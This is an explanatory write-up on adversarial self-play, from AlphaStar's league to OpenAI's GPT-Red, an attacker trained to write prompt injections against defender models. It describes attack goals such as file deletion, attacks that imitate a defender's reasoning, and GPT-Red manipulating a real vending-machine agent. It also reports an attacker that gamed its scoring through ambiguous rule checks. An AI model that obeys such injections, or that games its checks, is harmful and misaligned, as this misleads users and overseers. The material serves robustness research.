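Training against a population of models goes back to fictitious play, in which a player responds to all of its opponent's past moves. In fictitious self-play, the training program saves copies of a model as it learns, and the current version plays against randomly chosen copies.

Suppose a defender has trained against three attackers in turn, each with its own tactic. If it now trains only against the newest, it loses no reward by forgetting how to handle the first. If each attacker instead supplies a third of the exchanges, the defender can lose up to a third of its reward by forgetting how to handle one of them. This removes much of the incentive to cycle between defenses, dropping old ones as it learns new ones.

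Equal shares waste many games on opponents that the learner already beats. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore made the choice depend on the learner's results. Learner A meets saved opponent B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all candidates C. They used two versions of f. One, (1 − x)^p, favours the opponents that A finds hardest. The other, x(1 − x), favours opponents of about A's own strength. With three opponents and p = 2, the shares of games are as follows:

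| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | Favouring hard opponents | Favouring even matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

Favouring hard opponents stops an agent from ignoring a rare strategy that beats it. But an agent that almost never wins learns little, so the program switches struggling agents to evenly matched opponents. R-Zero favours questions of medium difficulty for the same reason.

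### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, trained in what its developers call a league. Twelve agents learned at once, and the program regularly saved frozen copies of them as new opponents, almost 900 in all. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units, so the league had agents for each race:

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Returns to its starting weights? |
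|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all saved players (50%), and past exploiters and main agents that it can no longer beat (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | The main agents, or their earlier versions while it is losing badly | Each time the program saves a copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | In a quarter of cases when the program saves a copy |

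An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares it to a friend who helps you practise by exposing your flaws. The adversary that beat KataGo was this kind of player, but KataGo had not trained against one. Main exploiters join the league once they beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when they reach a time limit. They then start again, which encourages them to find a different way to win.

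In smaller experiments with main agents only, Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents. The last column gives the lowest win rate against any earlier version, averaged over training, so a low figure indicates forgetting:

| Opponents | Strength (Elo rating) | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All earlier versions, in equal shares | 1,143 | 69% |
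| Earlier versions, chosen by win rate | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half chosen by win rate | 1,540 | 71% |

Playing only the latest version made an agent strong but prone to forgetting how to beat earlier versions. Playing only old versions made it weaker but less prone to forgetting, and mixing the two kept both advantages. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

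AlphaStar's agents also shared a starting point, since all agents of the same race began as copies of a network that had learned to imitate human games. In the small experiments, agents trained without human data had a rating of 149, while imitation alone gave 936. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a player who has mastered ground units does worse at first when it tries air units, and is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to make them work. The ring weakness in KataGo persisted for much the same reason. The league made better use of strategies that the agents could reach, but it relied on people to supply many of them.

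The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Its opponents didn't know whom they were playing, so these games didn't test whether someone could find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. DeepMind quotes a professional player who said he could still spot some weaknesses.

Leagues also take a lot of computing power. Each of the twelve agents used 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days, or about 17,000 chip-days in total. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes another team's attempt to rebuild the league, in which one training period for the exploiters took more than ten days.

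### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. Some are indirect, like those in the Gemini work, and others are direct, which means that the attacker writes a message in the conversation itself. Wallace and colleagues describe the training loop as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal, such as getting the defender to delete files.
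2. The attacker receives limited information, usually the user's latest message and the original content at that place.
3. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It may do this several times before it submits a final version.
4. The program checks whether the attack is allowed. A forbidden attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
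6. Both models receive rewards, and reinforcement learning updates them.

During step 3, the attacker often sees what the defender did and the probability the defender assigned to each token. The attacker can also write code that tests many variants of an attack. The program discards the trial exchanges and trains the defender only on the final attack.

The checks in step 4 serve the same purpose as Self-RedTeam's reward for keeping the seed's intent. An attacker that could rewrite anything would win by means that no real attacker has. GPT-Red is therefore allowed to edit only one tool response or a small set of unprotected files, and some tasks also restrict an attack's length or format. In tasks about harmful requests, the program rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to, for example, translate it. Wallace and colleagues call these checks highly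 effective, but they base this on reading examples and give no error rate.

Some attackers in the project still learned to exploit the scoring. For direct injections, a program checks whether the defender has broken a rule. One attacker specialised in requests that make the rule or its check ambiguous, so an attack can count as successful even when the defender's answer is reasonable. Training on such requests may teach the defender more about the checking program than about security.

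The rewards depend on the task. With indirect injections, the attacker has to reach its goal, while the defender has to ignore the attack and complete the user's original task. A defender that stopped working whenever it saw something suspicious would earn little, which discourages over-refusal. With harmful requests, a model scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is rewarded for a higher score and the defender for a lower one.

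The final run used about as much computation as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run, though they don't give an absolute figure for the computation. They also included ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would keep its general abilities.

### How far this is self-play from a shared start

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a suite of earlier OpenAI models that included GPT-5.5, so at least one opponent was initially the same model as the attacker. None of the opponents shared weights with the attacker during training.

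It is less clear whether the defenders in the final run kept learning. Wallace and colleagues say in their general description that GPT-Red and its defenders train simultaneously, but for the final run they mention only "a suite of past defender models". If the GPT-5.5 defender was learning, it and GPT-Red were both training from the same starting model, but if it was frozen, GPT-Red was attacking a fixed copy of its own starting model.

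In the controlled experiments, the attacker and defender started from different models, so we can't tell from this work whether starting as a copy made GPT-Red better or worse.

### What the controlled experiments found

Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model with attack instructions, a frozen model that could also test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker that kept learning. They measured how well each defender resisted direct injections it had not seen. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

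This is stronger evidence for a learning opponent than Liu and colleagues' comparison with stored requests, because even the frozen models wrote new attacks, and one could revise each attack based on the defender's responses. It also differs from Wen and colleagues' result, in which a frozen attacker produced the safer but less useful defender. But Wallace and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also don't give over-refusal rates for these defenders, so a defender might look more robust because it had become more cautious.

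They also matched attackers and defenders from different stages of one run. Later attackers did better against nearly every saved defender, old or new. The attacker therefore seemed to keep its earlier skills, unlike AlphaStar's agents when they played only against their latest versions.

For two other findings, they state the result without showing data:

- An attacker trained alone did well against its own target but worse against others, and was more likely to repeat one style of attack.
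- In preliminary runs with a single learning defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks.

The second finding is the main reason to use a population, but we don't know how often the collapse happened or how many defenders it takes to prevent it.

### Why several defenders can prevent a collapse

A simple example shows what a population can add. Suppose an attacker has three tactics and faces two defenders equally often. Its chances of success are as follows:

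| Tactic | First defender | Second defender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the attacker can't tell the two defenders apart, its best choice is to use attack C every time, so it still collapses to a single attack. If it can test an attack before submitting it, it can use A against the first defender and B against the second, and succeed 70% of the time. The variety of attacks therefore depends on the attacker's access to the defenders, how many there are, and how much they differ. If C worked 90% of the time on both, the attacker would have no reason to use anything else.

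In a separate run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tested each attack that had worked on one defender against the other eight. Many attacks failed to transfer. They conclude that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. This conclusion fits the example, since GPT-Red can also test its attacks.

Poor transfer doesn't measure how many kinds of attack there were, though. An attacker could use one tactic throughout and tailor the details to each defender, and the attacks might still fail against other models. Sorting the attacks by tactic and comparing them with those from a single-defender run would be more informative. One class of attack, which presents the attacker's text as the defender's own reasoning, did succeed reliably against a wide range of models.

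### Narrowing against one learning defender

In a follow-up to the experiment in which an attacker narrowed during co-training, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, added a run with a frozen defender. A third run halved the attacker's learning rate. The spread is again the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal, as a share of the untrained attacker's:

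| | Defender learns | Defender frozen | Defender learns, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread after 12 updates | 89% | 50% | 99% |
| Spread after 24 updates | 55% | 52% | 71% |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

An attack counts as successful here if it works against the original, untrained defender. A learning defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. This may help reconcile the earlier results, since Liu and colleagues found more even use of tactics with a learning defender, but a longer run might have shown less of a difference. The slower attacker kept more of its variety, partly because it had learned less. At points where about half the attacks succeeded, it was less varied than the ordinary attacker facing a learning defender.

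Each condition had only one run, and the first two conditions differed even before the defender's first update, when their settings were still identical. The gap after 12 updates is probably too large to be due to chance, because Tava's three earlier runs had varied by only about 7 points at that stage.

Tava attributes the narrowing to a reward that depends only on success. From the first batch onwards, successful attacks were more similar to each other than attacks in general were. The new attacks closest to an earlier success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the others, even just after a defender update. An attacker trained on this reward moves towards the cluster of attacks that already work. If that explanation is right, a population helps only when its members fail in different ways, so that the successes don't form one cluster. Tava used a single defender and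 didn't test this. The defender's updates were also small, about twelve steps each, so more thorough training might have broken up the cluster.

### GPT-5.6 trained on a fixed attacker's output

GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues state in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-Red had finished its own training by then. GPT-5.6 therefore faced a fixed adversary from its own family of models.

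GPT-Red blurs the contrast between self-play and fixed adversaries, because it became strong by learning against a population of models but was no longer learning while GPT-5.6 trained. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that malicious users can't exploit its skill at attacking models.

### GPT-5.6's robustness

The results vary widely from test to test:

| Test | Attacks that succeed against GPT-5.6 |
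|---|---|
| Human attacks from a 2025 competition | None |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red, in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Attacks, datasets and areas of use held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

OpenAI supplied all of these figures, including the 23%. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that figure alongside a success rate above 90% against GPT-5. The last row is the hardest test, because Wallace and colleagues chose attacks that had already worked and kept whole areas out of training. Robustness to these attacks rose to between 50% and 89%. GPT-5.6 had clearly learned something general, but almost half the attacks in the worst category still succeeded.

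The figure of under 4% is an average over individual attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts it at about 3.8% and notes that many attacks would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 54% in 20 attempts and 98% in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are easier than others, so the true figures are probably lower. OpenAI ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses for its deployed models.

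Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with earlier models. Against attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning, for example, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. They didn't train a version of GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks, so some of that improvement may come from better general abilities or other safety training. They also report, without giving figures, that GPT-5.6 lost no ordinary ability and doesn't refuse more legitimate requests.

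Most of these tests rely on GPT-Red or related models, which also supplied the training data. GPT-Red could revise its attacks against GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, so that test involved adaptation. The experience with KataGo suggests a harder test, which would train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. The human attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but people wrote them against older models and couldn't adjust them to GPT-5.6.

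According to its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used outside testers besides GPT-Red, as well as an automated search that spent over 700,000 GPU-hours looking for general ways around the model's safeguards. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red's results "look very promising", but this is an outside opinion and not an independent test.

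### The comparison with people

In the competition, human testers had tried to make GPT-5.1 follow hidden instructions. OpenAI gave GPT-Red the same scenarios, which were not among its training tasks. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers succeeded in 13%.

Training explains only part of the gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack did about as well as the people, and it improved substantially once it could test its attacks on the defender, so some of GPT-Red's advantage comes from repeated testing. When both models had the same number of tests, GPT-Red still did better, so training also helped. On ten other tasks, which involved stealing data from a coding agent, the two performed similarly on the easy tasks and GPT-Red did better on the hard ones.

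GPT-Red's attacks also work outside simulations. After practising against a simulated copy of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red got the real agent to lower prices and cancel another customer's order.

Each of these scenarios came with a goal and a place to attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red is also weak at attacks that use images or develop over a conversation, and it had less training on both. OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack that a person found and has it search for variations.

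GPT-Red's best-known discovery is an attack that imitates the defender's reasoning. Researchers outside OpenAI described a very similar attack at about the same time, so the discovery doesn't show whether GPT-Red can find attacks that people miss. OpenAI has since acknowledged the researchers' work but says GPT-Red found the attack first.

### Whether the loop improves itself

Wallace and colleagues describe the process as a flywheel, in which today's models make tomorrow's more robust. It can sustain itself only if better attackers lead to more robust models and those models lead to even better attackers.

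There is some evidence for the first half. Each recent model trained on attacks from a stronger predecessor of GPT-Red, and attack success fell with every release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. The second half is mostly an expectation. OpenAI also gave each new attacker more computation, and could start it from a better model, so the attackers might have improved without tougher opponents. People still build the tasks, choose the goals and write the checks for this loop.

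Training could also slow down as it succeeds. If only 0.05% of direct injections work, an attacker at GPT-Red's level would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts against GPT-5.6, giving reinforcement learning few successes to learn from. A population of models partly addresses this problem. The next attacker could first train against older, weaker models, as AlphaStar's struggling exploiters did, then move on to GPT-5.6 once it wins often enough to learn.
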